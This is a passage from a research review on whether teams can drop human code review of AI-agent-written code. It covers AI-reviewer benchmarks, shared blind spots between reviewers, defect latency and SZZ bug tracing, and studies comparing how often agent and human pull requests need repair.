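These results don't show that agents are worse than people at anticipating defects. The original developers and their reviewers would score zero on this benchmark, because the developers made every one of these mistakes and the reviewers missed them. The benchmark also leaves out defects that people haven't discovered yet, and agents lose no points for adding needless precautions.

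Opus 5 scored 36% after self-review and found 64% of escaped bugs as a reviewer in CRBugBench, but the tests are too different for the gap to show that agents are blind to their own mistakes. In CRBugBench the model had five chances to name a bug, while in the self-review test it had to repair the defect without breaking anything else.

### When two checks miss the same defect

A team without human reviewers will probably use several automated checks, so it needs to know how often they all miss the same defect. Suppose a project's changes contain 1,000 defects and two AI reviewers each miss 30% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 300 defects that the first missed, so 90 escape. If both miss the same defects, all 300 escape.

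Most real cases are probably in between, even for reviewers with nothing in common, because some defects are harder for everyone to find. Suppose that 800 of the defects are ordinary and 200 are hard, and that each AI reviewer misses 15% of the ordinary ones and 90% of the hard ones, which is still 30% overall. We can compare adding a second AI reviewer with adding a person who misses 60% of each kind.

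| | Ordinary defects | Hard defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the code | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed by one AI reviewer | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Missed by two AI reviewers | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Missed by one AI reviewer and a person | 72 | 108 | 180 |

The person finds far fewer defects than either AI reviewer, but is just as useful as a second AI reviewer when used as the second check, because the defects that are hard for the AI reviewers aren't especially hard for the person. Whether real reviewers are like this has to be tested. The CRBugBench results are some evidence that they are, since Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught.

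The benefit of human review also depends on the reviewer reading the code independently. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the attention of the developers, who found more minor issues but no additional serious ones and didn't save time.

There is also direct evidence that AI reviewers miss the same defects as each other. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged? (2026)* tested eight agents on 265 changes to widely used C, C++ and Rust projects, each with a known vulnerability. The agents individually found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, but all eight missed the same 23. If their misses had been independent, we would expect all eight to miss fewer than four, even if every agent except the best had found only 32.5%. Some of the 23 may be very hard to find,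 in which case a human reviewer might have missed them too.

Models from different companies can make the same mistake. One of Patel and colleagues' tasks was to change the order in which a library did two things. The new order made the library read the output of a user's function twice, which is a defect because some functions produce output that can be read only once. None of the 11 models, from five developers, avoided it, although the fix took only one line. A separate reviewer might have noticed the defect, but the case counts against Monperrus's suggestion that agreement among different models could make up for shared blind spots.

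### The case for dropping human review

The strongest case for dropping human review requires only that AI reviewers do better than people would in practice, at a cost that makes the switch worthwhile.

Careful review is slow. McIntosh and colleagues cite a guideline that people shouldn't review more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the 922-line change at Bashi AI would take more than four and a half hours to review. If all 263 changes the startup merged in two weeks had been that size, reviewing them would have been full-time work for about 15 people. Few companies will pay for this, so the alternative to AI review is often a quick skim that delays the change and catches little. People may also dislike the work. Some of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed worry about burnout as programmers spend less time writing code, which many enjoy, and more time reviewing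 it.

Human review also lets many defects through even when teams take it seriously, as the Qt data show. AI reviewers can examine every change, and a team can get more scrutiny for little extra money. In CRBugBench, detection improved by up to 5.8%, at about 10% more cost, when instructions encouraged the reviewer to explore further. The time people save could go into better tests or faster repairs, which might prevent more harm than reading code does. If agents do most future maintenance, some of the readability problems that reviewers spend time on may also matter less.

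This is a good argument for small, self-contained changes whose failures would do little harm and be easy to notice. It is much weaker for large changes to private systems, where AI reviewers perform worst and a mistake may depend on something not written down in the code. Yang and colleagues recommend putting more human and automated effort into complex changes, and still see a need for human reviewers because even the best agent missed more than 20% of known bugs. Pereira and colleagues advise against letting AI reviewers decide what gets merged, although they based that advice on weaker systems.

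The argument also leaves out what people learn by reviewing each other's code. Even if an AI reviewer found every bug in a change, the team might have nobody who understands the code well enough to tell when the requirements are wrong.

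## How long do defects stay hidden, and how is that measured?

Many defects stay hidden for months, and security flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average. To estimate these times, researchers usually start from a fix and trace the defect back to the change that introduced it. This method often identifies the wrong change, and it can't include defects that nobody has found. Long latencies also delay the visible effects of weaker review. In a simple model where defects take a year to surface on average, a team that stops reviewing lets through 150% more defects immediately but sees only 33% more failures after three months.

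### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed for customers around the world, and Microsoft took most of a day to restore them. In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) blamed "a latent Windows defect" in the gateway servers that carry traffic for its email service. Its preliminary report had traced the defect to a July update, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The update had passed load tests and run worldwide without problems for more than three months.

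The defect made parts of a Windows process compete for a lock, which only one of them can hold at a time, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker ones. Newer servers "proved more vulnerable than those in test labs", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. The outage came when maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

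Servers began to fail about 15 hours before Microsoft realised it had a serious problem, and engineers needed another 15 hours to start deploying a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Microsoft usually responds by undoing recent updates, but this had no effect because the faulty update was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. Even if a coding agent could write such a repair in minutes, someone would first have to find the cause among months of later changes.

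The outage isn't evidence about coding agents. Microsoft said on November 13 that it was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Microsoft made that statement two days before the preliminary report and didn't say in it who or what wrote the July change.

### Tracing a defect back from its repair

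Microsoft could date its defect because engineers investigated a single large failure in detail. Researchers who want to date thousands of defects need an automatic method, and most use a version of SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a programmer writes the rule so that it applies only above £50. The line of code has this history:

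| Date | Commit | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A programmer adds the delivery rule | `if total > 50:` |
| 10 June | A colleague renames a variable | `if basket > 50:` |
| 1 August | Someone fixes the bug | `if basket >= 50:` |

SZZ first looks for commits that repair bugs, which it can recognise by a word such as "fix" in the commit message or a link to a bug report. It finds the August commit and lists the existing lines that the commit deleted or changed, here just one. It then searches the project's version history for the last change to that line before the repair. Git does this with the `git blame` command.

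Because the variable was renamed, SZZ identifies the harmless June commit instead of the March commit that introduced the defect, and gives a latency of 52 days instead of 151. Later versions of SZZ are designed to skip changes to comments, spacing and names, but they don't always detect them.

SZZ has more trouble with omissions. Suppose the programmer also forgot to handle refunds, and a colleague repairs this by adding two new lines. Because the repair changes no existing line, there is nothing to trace. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.5% of bug repairs in the Linux kernel only add lines. In another 7.2%, the mistake is in a different file from the repair. Methods that depend on `git blame` therefore can't trace nearly a quarter of the kernel's bugs. The problem may be worse for security flaws, which developers mostly fix by adding new checks on inputs, according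 to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*.

The way a fix is committed can also cause errors. If the colleague who fixed the delivery rule had called the commit "tidy up checkout", SZZ might have missed the repair, leaving the defect out of the data. If the same commit had also changed some unrelated lines, SZZ would also have attributed the defect to whoever last changed those lines.

### How accurate are the newer versions?

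Linux developers often record which commit introduced the bug they are fixing, so researchers can check SZZ's results against those records. Risse and Böhme (2026) did this for 200 kernel fixes in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*. On average, 49% of the commits that the original SZZ flagged were correct, and it found 60% of the commits that had introduced the bugs. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54. None of six later refinements scored higher on this sample. LLM4SZZ, a 2025 version that uses a language model to judge the candidate commits, scored 0.64.

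Risse and Böhme then gave the task to an AI agent. The agent reads the repair and decides whether any of the commits found by SZZ could have caused the bug. If none could, it does a binary search through older versions of the affected files to find when the bug appeared. This raised the score to 0.77. A simpler agent, which searches the files' whole history for short pieces of text taken from the repair, reached 0.81. Lyu and colleagues built a similar agent that also outperformed LLM4SZZ, particularly for bugs whose cause was in another file.

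The agents still depend on good records. On 100 newer kernel repairs, which the model couldn't have seen during training, the first agent scored 0.81 with the commit message and 0.73 without it. Kernel developers keep unusually careful records, which may help. The same agent scored only 0.60 on 243 bugs from Apache Software Foundation projects.

These errors can make latencies look too short, as when code has been renamed or reorganised since the defect was introduced, or too long, as when SZZ traces the defect to an old, unrelated line. If agents' code or repairs differ in style from people's, comparisons that use SZZ will favour one group. No version of SZZ can date a defect that nobody has repaired.

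Some defects don't have a single date of introduction. On average, at least four commits contributed to each vulnerability in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*. In one Linux case, a programmer introduced a memory error in 2015, another removed it about a year later without recognising it as a security problem, and a third brought it back six months after that. Someone fixed it permanently within a month of its return. The error lasted more than a year if counted from the first commit, but less than a month if counted from the one that brought it back.

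### What latency studies have found

Chen, Nagappan and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs*, avoided SZZ by using the bug reports of 20 Apache projects, which often list the affected versions. They took the earliest listed version as the one that introduced the bug, and called a bug dormant if nobody reported it until after the next version came out. In the median version, 33% of the bugs introduced were dormant. Of the bugs reported against the median version, 18.9% had come from an earlier one. A manager who judged each version by its own bug reports would therefore miss many of its defects and wrongly attribute some earlier defects to it.

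The true share of dormant bugs may be higher, because people who report a bug may list only the versions they use without checking older ones. Chen and colleagues also had to leave out about a quarter of the bugs because their reports listed no version.

Chen and colleagues read 714 bug reports and found that dormant bugs mostly came from unusual cases and mistakes in the order or conditions in which code runs, while other bugs mostly came from functions that were written incorrectly. Dormant bugs took a median of five days to fix, compared with eight for the others, but the fixes were nearly twice as long and came from more experienced developers. Teams that stop reading their code could struggle to make such fixes, because they may have fewer people with the necessary experience.

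Vulnerabilities last longer. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. They estimated average lifetimes over large groups rather than dating each vulnerability exactly, and checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were already known. The average lifetime was about four years. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These lifetimes run until repair, so they are slightly longer than defect latency, which ends at discovery.

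Kees Cook's *Security bug lifetime* (2016) cites a 2010 analysis that put the average lifetime of a Linux kernel security bug at about five years. That analysis covered only 80 vulnerabilities, and Cook extended it to 557. Estimates depend heavily on the method. Alexopoulos and colleagues report lifetimes that differ by an order of magnitude from those in an earlier study that could calculate only a lower bound.

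Ordinary bugs probably surface sooner than vulnerabilities, because users run into them during normal work, while a vulnerability may have no effect until someone looks for it. The four-year average is therefore a poor guide to most mistakes that agents make, but a reasonable warning about their security flaws. Automated testing may not reveal vulnerabilities much sooner. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant drop in the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities after projects adopted fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs.

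They also found that the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year had been rising, partly because the code was getting older. The average can also rise when a project searches thoroughly and fixes many ten-year-old flaws, even though fewer vulnerabilities then remain in the code.

### Survival and hazard

Statisticians use two functions to describe how long defects stay hidden. The survival function, S(t), is the share of defects still undiscovered at age t. The hazard is the rate at which people discover the remaining defects. If the hazard is 5% a month, people find about 5% of the remaining defects in the next month.

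Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that the hazard stays constant. A vulnerability that has been in the code for six years is then as likely to come to light next month as one from last week. With a mean lifetime of m, the survival function is

S(t) = e^(−t/m)

and the hazard is 1/m. If the mean is four years, 78% of vulnerabilities survive their first year and 8% are still there after ten. About 6% would last at least 11 years, the age of a Linux bug that could crash the kernel and that iTnews reported in November 2026.

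A constant hazard simplifies calculations, but it may not hold for ordinary bugs. Users probably find the obvious ones first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and the hazard falls with age. The distribution then has a long tail, with a few defects lasting far longer than most. After a year with few new bug reports, a team might think it had found nearly every defect, even though the hard-to-find ones could remain.

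### Why recent code looks clean

Any study of latency has to stop at some point, and some defects will surface only later. These defects are right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the event happened. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They know who these patients are and the minimum time each has survived, and standard methods can use that information. Software researchers don't have a list of undiscovered defects, so a dataset of known bugs leaves those defects out.

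The resulting error can be large. Suppose a team has used agents for two years, the agents have introduced defects at a steady rate, and the defects take 12 months on average to surface, with a constant hazard. By the end, people will have found about 57% of the defects. The average latency of those will be only 5.7 months, less than half the true figure, because the slow ones from the second year are mostly still hidden. A researcher who didn't correct for this could conclude that agents' defects surface much sooner than they do.

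One way around the problem is to track every merged PR, instead of every defect, and record when someone first finds a defect in it. PRs without a known defect stay in the data as censored cases, so recent ones count only for the time people have had to find a defect. This allows a fair comparison of PRs at the same age, but it still can't distinguish PRs that have no defects from those whose defects are hidden.

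*The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) calls the effect on datasets "snoring". A class, which is a self-contained piece of a program, snores if it contains defects but the dataset lists it as clean because nobody has found any of them yet. In BookKeeper, an Apache data-storage project, the class `BookieProtocol` looked clean in the seventh and eighth releases at the time, but anyone who checked after the eleventh release would have marked it as defective in both.

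The study measured how much this harms programs that predict which classes have defects, using more than 4,000 defects from 19 Apache projects. The researchers trained 15 such programs twice, once using only the defects known at the time and once including those discovered later. Without the later discoveries, every program missed more of the defective classes, because some of the examples it learned from were wrongly labeled as clean. The classes it flagged were about as likely to be defective either way.

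Falessi and colleagues then removed from the training data the classes that looked clean in the latest release. The share of defective classes that the programs found rose by about 30%. Removing one more release sometimes helped further, but removing more than that made the predictions worse, because the remaining data was too sparse and out of date.

It isn't clear how long researchers must wait before they can trust a record that shows no defects. When Falessi and colleagues check their results, they ignore the most recent half of each project's releases, citing their earlier work to argue that this leaves an error of no more than 1%. But they also cite that work as showing that more than 25% of defective classes remain unidentified even after ignoring half the releases. These statements appear to conflict, and the difference would matter a great deal when choosing a waiting period.

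Snoring affects agent-written code more than almost any other code, because nearly all of it is recent. A comparison of known defects would favor agent-written code over code that people wrote in 2020, even if agents made just as many mistakes.

### What happens to failures after review stops?

A simple model shows how latency delays the effects of weaker review. Suppose a team introduces 100 defects a month and reviewers remove 60 of them before the merge, so 40 escape. The escaped defects surface at a constant hazard rate, after 12 months on average, and the team repairs each one immediately.

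If this goes on for long enough, the backlog of latent defects settles at 480, which is the 40 that escape each month multiplied by the 12 months they stay hidden on average. At that size, one-twelfth of the backlog, or 40 defects, surfaces each month, so as many leave the backlog as enter it.

Now suppose the team stops reviewing. All 100 defects escape each month, but at first only 40 still surface, because those come from a backlog that built up under the old rules. If B is the backlog, it grows by 100 − B/12 a month. Starting from 480, after t months it is

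B(t) = 1,200 − 720e^(−t/12)

and the number surfacing each month is one-twelfth of that:

100 − 60e^(−t/12)

| Months after review stops | Defects escaping per month | Defects surfacing per month | Rise in visible failures | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 40 | | 480 |
| 3 | 100 | 53 | 33% | 639 |
| 6 | 100 | 64 | 59% | 763 |
| 12 | 100 | 78 | 95% | 935 |
| 24 | 100 | 92 | 130% | 1,103 |

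Escapes rise by 150% on the first day, but half of the eventual increase in failures takes more than eight months to appear. During the first month the team would see about 42 failures instead of 40, and a count of that size can easily vary by six from month to month by chance.

Resuming review doesn't remove the defects that escaped while it was stopped. If the team starts reviewing again after three months, 180 extra defects will have escaped and only about 21 of them will have surfaced. The other 159 will still be in the code, and about 59 of those will remain hidden a year later. The team might well remember the experiment as a success, because it saved three months of reviewing and saw only 21 extra failures.

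### What the model leaves out

The 12-month mean and the 60% reviewer catch rate are assumptions. The model also rests on the assumptions that every defect eventually surfaces, that repairs introduce no new defects, and that the team writes code at a constant rate. Teams that adopt agents usually produce more code, which would make both escapes and failures rise faster, but managers could easily attribute the extra failures to the extra output.

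Another assumption is that reviewers catch a representative mix of defects. If they mostly catch obvious bugs that users would soon have noticed, failures will rise faster after review stops than the table shows. If they are better at spotting subtle defects, failures will rise more slowly and the backlog will grow more.

The model also assumes that latency doesn't depend on review. But people who read new changes sometimes notice old defects in the surrounding code, so defects may take longer to surface if a team stops reading. Suppose the mean latency rises from 12 months to 16 when review stops. The number of defects surfacing each month would fall from 40 to 30 at first and stay below 40 for more than two months. After three months it would be only 42, although the backlog would have reached about 670.

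Long-tailed latency changes the results in ways that depend on the length of the tail. For any distribution of latencies, the number surfacing t months after review stops is

40 + 60 × (1 − S(t))

because 40 a month would have surfaced anyway, and the 60 extra defects that escape each month have had at most t months to surface. Suppose that 90% of defects have a mean latency of 12 months, as before, but the other 10% have a mean of ten years. After three months, 52 defects would surface per month, almost the same as the 53 in the original model. But the backlog before the change would eventually have settled at 912 instead of 480. A team that only counted failures would have almost no way of telling which of these situations it was in.

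If the mean stays at 12 months, a longer tail has to come with more defects that surface quickly. Suppose 80% of defects have a mean latency of three months and 20% have a mean of four years. Failures would then rise by 78% in the first three months, a much clearer warning than a 33% rise. But the defects that surface would be a poor guide to those still hidden. Before review stopped, defects with the four-year mean would make up only a fifth of those surfacing each month but four-fifths of the backlog.

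For security flaws, the warning could be much weaker. If vulnerabilities take four years on average to surface, as Alexopoulos and colleagues found, then three months after review stops, the number surfacing each month will have risen by only 9%, from 40 to just under 44.

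## Does merged agent code need more repair than human code?

Merged agent code may need slightly more repair than human code in the first few weeks, but the answer depends on what researchers count as repair. In popular open-source projects in 2025, agents' pull requests were followed by a fix within a month more often than people's were. Over longer periods, most studies found that developers changed agents' code no sooner than human code, and two attempts to trace bugs to their origin found no excess from agents. These results all compare agents with people and cover only problems that somebody noticed, so they provide much less evidence about what happens to agents' code when nobody reviews it.

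### Fixes within a month

The clearest evidence of extra repair comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who followed merged PRs from the first half of 2025 in projects with at least 500 stars. For each PR, they looked for a later bug-fix PR that was merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. Many such pairs are unrelated, so a language model judged whether the later PR repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A researcher checked samples of these judgements and found that 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

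Of the merged PRs, 74 of 2,012 by agents (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 by people (2.34%) had a verified fix, a difference of about one additional fix for every 75 PRs. Within the same project, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' PRs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the difference is probably real but could be small.

More fixes don't necessarily mean more defects. The agent that wrote the original PR also opened 69.6% of the fixes. Someone who works with an agent can merge its code after a quick look, notice a problem and ask for a correction an hour later, which creates a second PR. A person writing the code by hand might have found the same problem before the merge. Half of the fixes came in the first week, so some may be unfinished work rather than latent defects.

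A 30-day window is also more likely to catch defects that people find quickly. If users of agents try out each new feature immediately, they will find defects sooner, and agent code could get more fixes in the first month without having more defects. The method misses later repairs, repairs in other files and repairs that developers fold into larger changes, so both percentages are minimums.

### Reverts and incidents

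A revert undoes an earlier change, so a high revert rate would suggest that a team is merging code it later regrets. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged PRs for 90 days and found reverts for 6.1% of Codex's PRs, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish. Kraishan concludes that agents differ more from one another than agents in general differ from people.

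These percentages probably overstate how often anyone reverted the PRs. Kraishan took the file that each PR changed most and checked whether any commit to that file in the next 90 days had a message describing a revert. Such a commit may have reverted someone else's change. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, report much lower revert rates for individual commits: 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for people in the same projects. A PR can contain several commits, which explains some of the gap, but a file that many people edit will have reverts no matter who wrote the PR.

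Codex's low rate may also reflect where its PRs came from. Kraishan took the human PRs from 810 projects, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent PRs came from those projects. More than half of Codex's PRs must have come from projects that contributed no human PRs to the comparison. If those projects were less active, or had a single developer who preferred to ask Codex for another change rather than revert, they would have few reverts whatever the quality of the code.

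Figures from companies that sell tools to software teams also conflict. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports a 242.7% rise in incidents per PR. Mergify, which sells tools for testing and merging PRs, reports that 1.9% of AI-assisted PRs break the main branch, compared with 4.4% of other PRs. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, because alarming figures help Faros sell measurement and reassuring ones help Mergify sell faster merging. Automated checks usually reveal a broken main branch quickly, so Mergify's figure is almost no use for measuring latent defects. Incidents are closer to the harm that matters, but a rise in incidents per PR doesn't show that agents' PRs caused them, and some may come from code that the customer merged long before.

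### How long agents' code stays unchanged

Other researchers follow the code itself and record when someone next changes or deletes it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the fear that agents' code is "disposable", meaning that teams merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged PRs in 215 projects until the end of 2025, and used survival analysis to compare agents' lines with human lines in the same project.

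When every PR counted equally, developers were about 17% less likely at any given time to change an agent's line than a human line that had survived equally long (hazard ratio 0.83). When every line counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Whether we count by line or by PR matters because a few PRs are enormous. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 human PRs. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches again. In that project, 91% of the human lines changed but only 1% of the human PRs did. Their real data has the same problem, since a single PR contributed 41.6% of Devin's lines. Counting by PR seems the better guide to a typical change, though counting by line might be more useful to a team that has just merged 10,000 lines.

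The apparent advantage came from Copilot and Codex. Devin's lines changed at about the human rate, and there were too few PRs from Cursor and Claude Code to tell. Timing could also explain the advantage, because the typical PR from Copilot, Codex, Cursor or Claude Code was merged about two months after the typical human one. Comparing these agents with people only within the same project and month raised the hazard ratio to 0.96, although few projects had both kinds of PR in the same month. The safest reading is that agents' lines didn't change sooner than people's, but it is much less certain that they lasted longer.

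Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, reached a similar result for whole files. They followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in 100 projects for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 181 bug-fix commits, compared with 284 for the human files.

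### Are the changes repairs?

Developers change lines for many reasons, so a survival rate alone doesn't measure defects. The findings about those reasons are less settled. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Will It Survive?* for the claim that changes to agents' code tend to be corrective, unlike changes to human code. But the current version finds almost the same mix of reasons for both. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed human lines.

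Even this small gap may come partly from how people and agents write commit messages. Rahman and colleagues sorted commits by keywords in their messages, and 15.9% of the commits that changed human code matched no keyword, compared with 10.6% of those that changed agents' code. Among the commits that matched, the share of bug fixes works out to 39.8% for agents' code and 38.6% for human code.

They also show how keyword matching can create a false difference between agent and human code. One of their keywords for security work is "auth". A search for those letters anywhere in a commit message also matches "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to credit themselves. Testing and security then seem to account for 29.7% of changes to agents' code and 18.8% of changes to human code. When the search matches only whole words, the shares are 3.9% and 3.5%.

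*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents' code needs more repair over a longer period. It followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Lines written by agents changed at about the same overall rate as lines written by people, but their rate of corrective changes was 46% higher. Within a project, months with a larger share of agent code tended to be followed by months with more corrective work, including work by people. We would expect this pattern if agents' mistakes were building up and surfacing later.

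Xia and Miller used rules to decide what each commit was for and a language model to settle unclear cases. Their labels agreed closely with one author's judgement on a sample of 100 commits. But the result may not be robust. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied the same design to their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a follow-up to their first paper, and found that the excess of corrective changes depended on how they classified the commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, which is about the level of agreement between two people.

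The follow-up also tested 88 ways of analysing how long lines survive. For Copilot and the other agents that work under a developer's supervision, the choice of analysis affected the size of the difference from human code but almost never its direction. For Devin, the choice determined whether the researchers found a difference at all. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines, so those lines aren't independent. After the researchers allowed for this, only three analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

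### Tracing bugs back to agents

Two groups instead started from bug fixes and used versions of SZZ to find out who had written the faulty code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with 2,275 human ones from the same Python projects. The study split the time each project had used agents into four equal periods and drew equal numbers of agent and human PRs from each. In every period, a smaller share of agent PRs than human PRs contained a commit that SZZ identified as the source of a later bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was tiny.

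The share also fell over time for agents, most clearly between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents, or the people checking their work, had improved. Right-censoring would produce the same fall, because they stopped collecting data in November 2025, which left less time for people to find bugs in later PRs. The comparison between agents and people is more reliable, since people had roughly the same time to find bugs in PRs from the same project and period.

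Khosravani and Mockus used a coarser method on far more data. For each bug that a person fixed, the researchers checked whether an agent had written the previous commit to the same file. A score of 1 would mean that agents caused bugs in proportion to their share of a project's commits. The scores were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, so agents seem to cause far fewer bugs than people.

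The method has a serious bias, however, because it counts only the fixes that people made. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, people wrote 27.4% of the fixes to agents' PRs and 89.1% of the fixes to human PRs. If those percentages held here, and agents and people made mistakes equally often, the method would give a ratio of about 0.31 in a project where agents wrote a small share of the code, which is close to the figure for Claude Code. The percentages may not apply, because they come from different agents and a few hundred fixes. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files, which would imply a much smaller bias. But the low ratios may still mostly reflect agents fixing their own mistakes.

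Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against a standard version of SZZ on 357 files with human bug fixes, and the two agreed in 99% of cases about whether an agent or a person had written the faulty change. This is weak evidence for the shortcut, because the standard version attributed the faulty change to an agent in only 1.1% of cases. A method that always attributed it to a person would also have agreed in about 99% of cases.

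### Why the results differ

| Study | What it counts | How long | Comparison | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | PRs with a verified fix | 30 days | Human PRs in the same projects | 1.62 times the odds |
| Kraishan | Revert messages on the most-changed file | 90 days | Human PRs, often from other projects | Codex lower, Devin higher, others similar |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line | At least 5 months | Human lines in the same projects | Later if PRs count equally, otherwise no clear difference |
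| Xia and Miller | Corrective changes to a line | Up to 13 months | Human lines in the same projects | 46% higher rate |
| Sawada and colleagues | Commits to a file | At least 6 months | Human files in the same projects | Fewer commits, smaller share of fixes |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | PRs that SZZ blames for a bug | Until November 2025 | Human PRs from the same projects and periods | Similar or slightly lower |
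| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits just before a human bug fix | Until autumn 2025 | Agents' share of all commits | 0.33 to 0.56 times the expected number |

Some of these results are compatible, because agents' PRs could need more fixes even if their code lasts longer. Suppose an agent adds 500 lines and somebody corrects one of them a few days later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would count a PR that needed fixing, while a researcher who tracks lines would see 499 of the 500 survive. The timing in *Will It Survive?* is also consistent with this explanation. Agents' lines had no survival advantage over human lines in the first two weeks, when most of the early fixes arrive, and their largest advantage came after 90 days.

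PR size can also distort a comparison. Kraishan measured follow-up work as the number of later commits per 100 changed lines, and Claude Code had by far the lowest median, 0.5 against 5.3 for people. But the median Claude Code PR changed 495 lines, while the median human PR changed 52. Three follow-up commits would give 0.6 for the Claude Code PR and 5.8 for the human one, so size alone could account for the difference.

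People also give agents different work. In the data behind *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 41.3% of the PRs from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code but 35.0% of human ones, and new features made up 47.3% of Devin's. Comparing PRs of the same type barely changed that paper's results, but a PR's type doesn't show whether people kept the hardest bugs for themselves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't adjust for type or size when they compared agents with people.

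The studies observe different agents. Most use AIDev, a dataset of agents' PRs that contains 814,522 from Codex but only 5,137 from Claude Code. When Khosravani and Mockus searched commits, they found 850,157 from Claude Code and 843 from Codex. Searching only for commits from Claude Code's own account would have found 3.3% of its total, because most of its commits appear under a developer's name with a note crediting the agent. The detection method can also change what kind of work an agent appears to do. New features made up 45% of Devin's PRs but 21% of its direct commits, while fixes made up 27% of its PRs and 46% of its direct commits.

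The AIDev data is also old. Its PRs date from before August 2025, and the companies behind these agents have since replaced the underlying models. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but people may also trust them with harder tasks. Xia and Miller, whose data includes changes up to May 2026, found the most corrective work, but their projects and methods differ too much from the others' to show whether the date contributed.

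### Agent code in the human group

Comparing agent code with human code requires code that people wrote, which is getting harder to find. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 PRs that changed configuration files for servers and cloud services. After they removed ordinary automation, 12.3% of the PRs that seemed to come from people had commits with traces of an AI agent. Some agents leave no trace, so the true share must be higher.

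Counting agent PRs as human usually hides a difference in fix rates rather than creating one. Suppose 2% of human PRs and 4% of agent PRs need a fix. If agents wrote 12.3% of the PRs labeled human, that group's rate rises to 2.2%, and agent PRs appear to need fixes 1.8 times as often instead of twice as often. If agents wrote half of them, the ratio falls to 1.3.

This probably had little effect on the studies that used human PRs from early 2025. Barrak and colleagues found fewer than 100 agent PRs a month before May 2025, but more than 8,000 in May 2026. It will affect later comparisons much more, including those in the last months of Xia and Miller's data. At a company where nearly all code involves an agent, the PRs without one may be too unusual to be a sensible baseline.

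The agent group isn't purely agent-written either. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged PRs that AIDev attributes to agents. Agents had made all the substantive changes in 67%, people had shared the work in 22%, people had done all of it in 6%, and the rest were unclear. Removing the human-written PRs didn't noticeably change their result, but some of the code they counted as agents' work already included a person's corrections.

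### Code that nobody touches

Code that goes unchanged for a year may be sound, but it may also be unused, in which case its defects do no harm until somebody relies on it. Or developers may avoid changing it because they don't understand it, which would be a warning sign. Sawada and colleagues mention both possibilities and advise against treating a low rate of maintenance as proof of quality.

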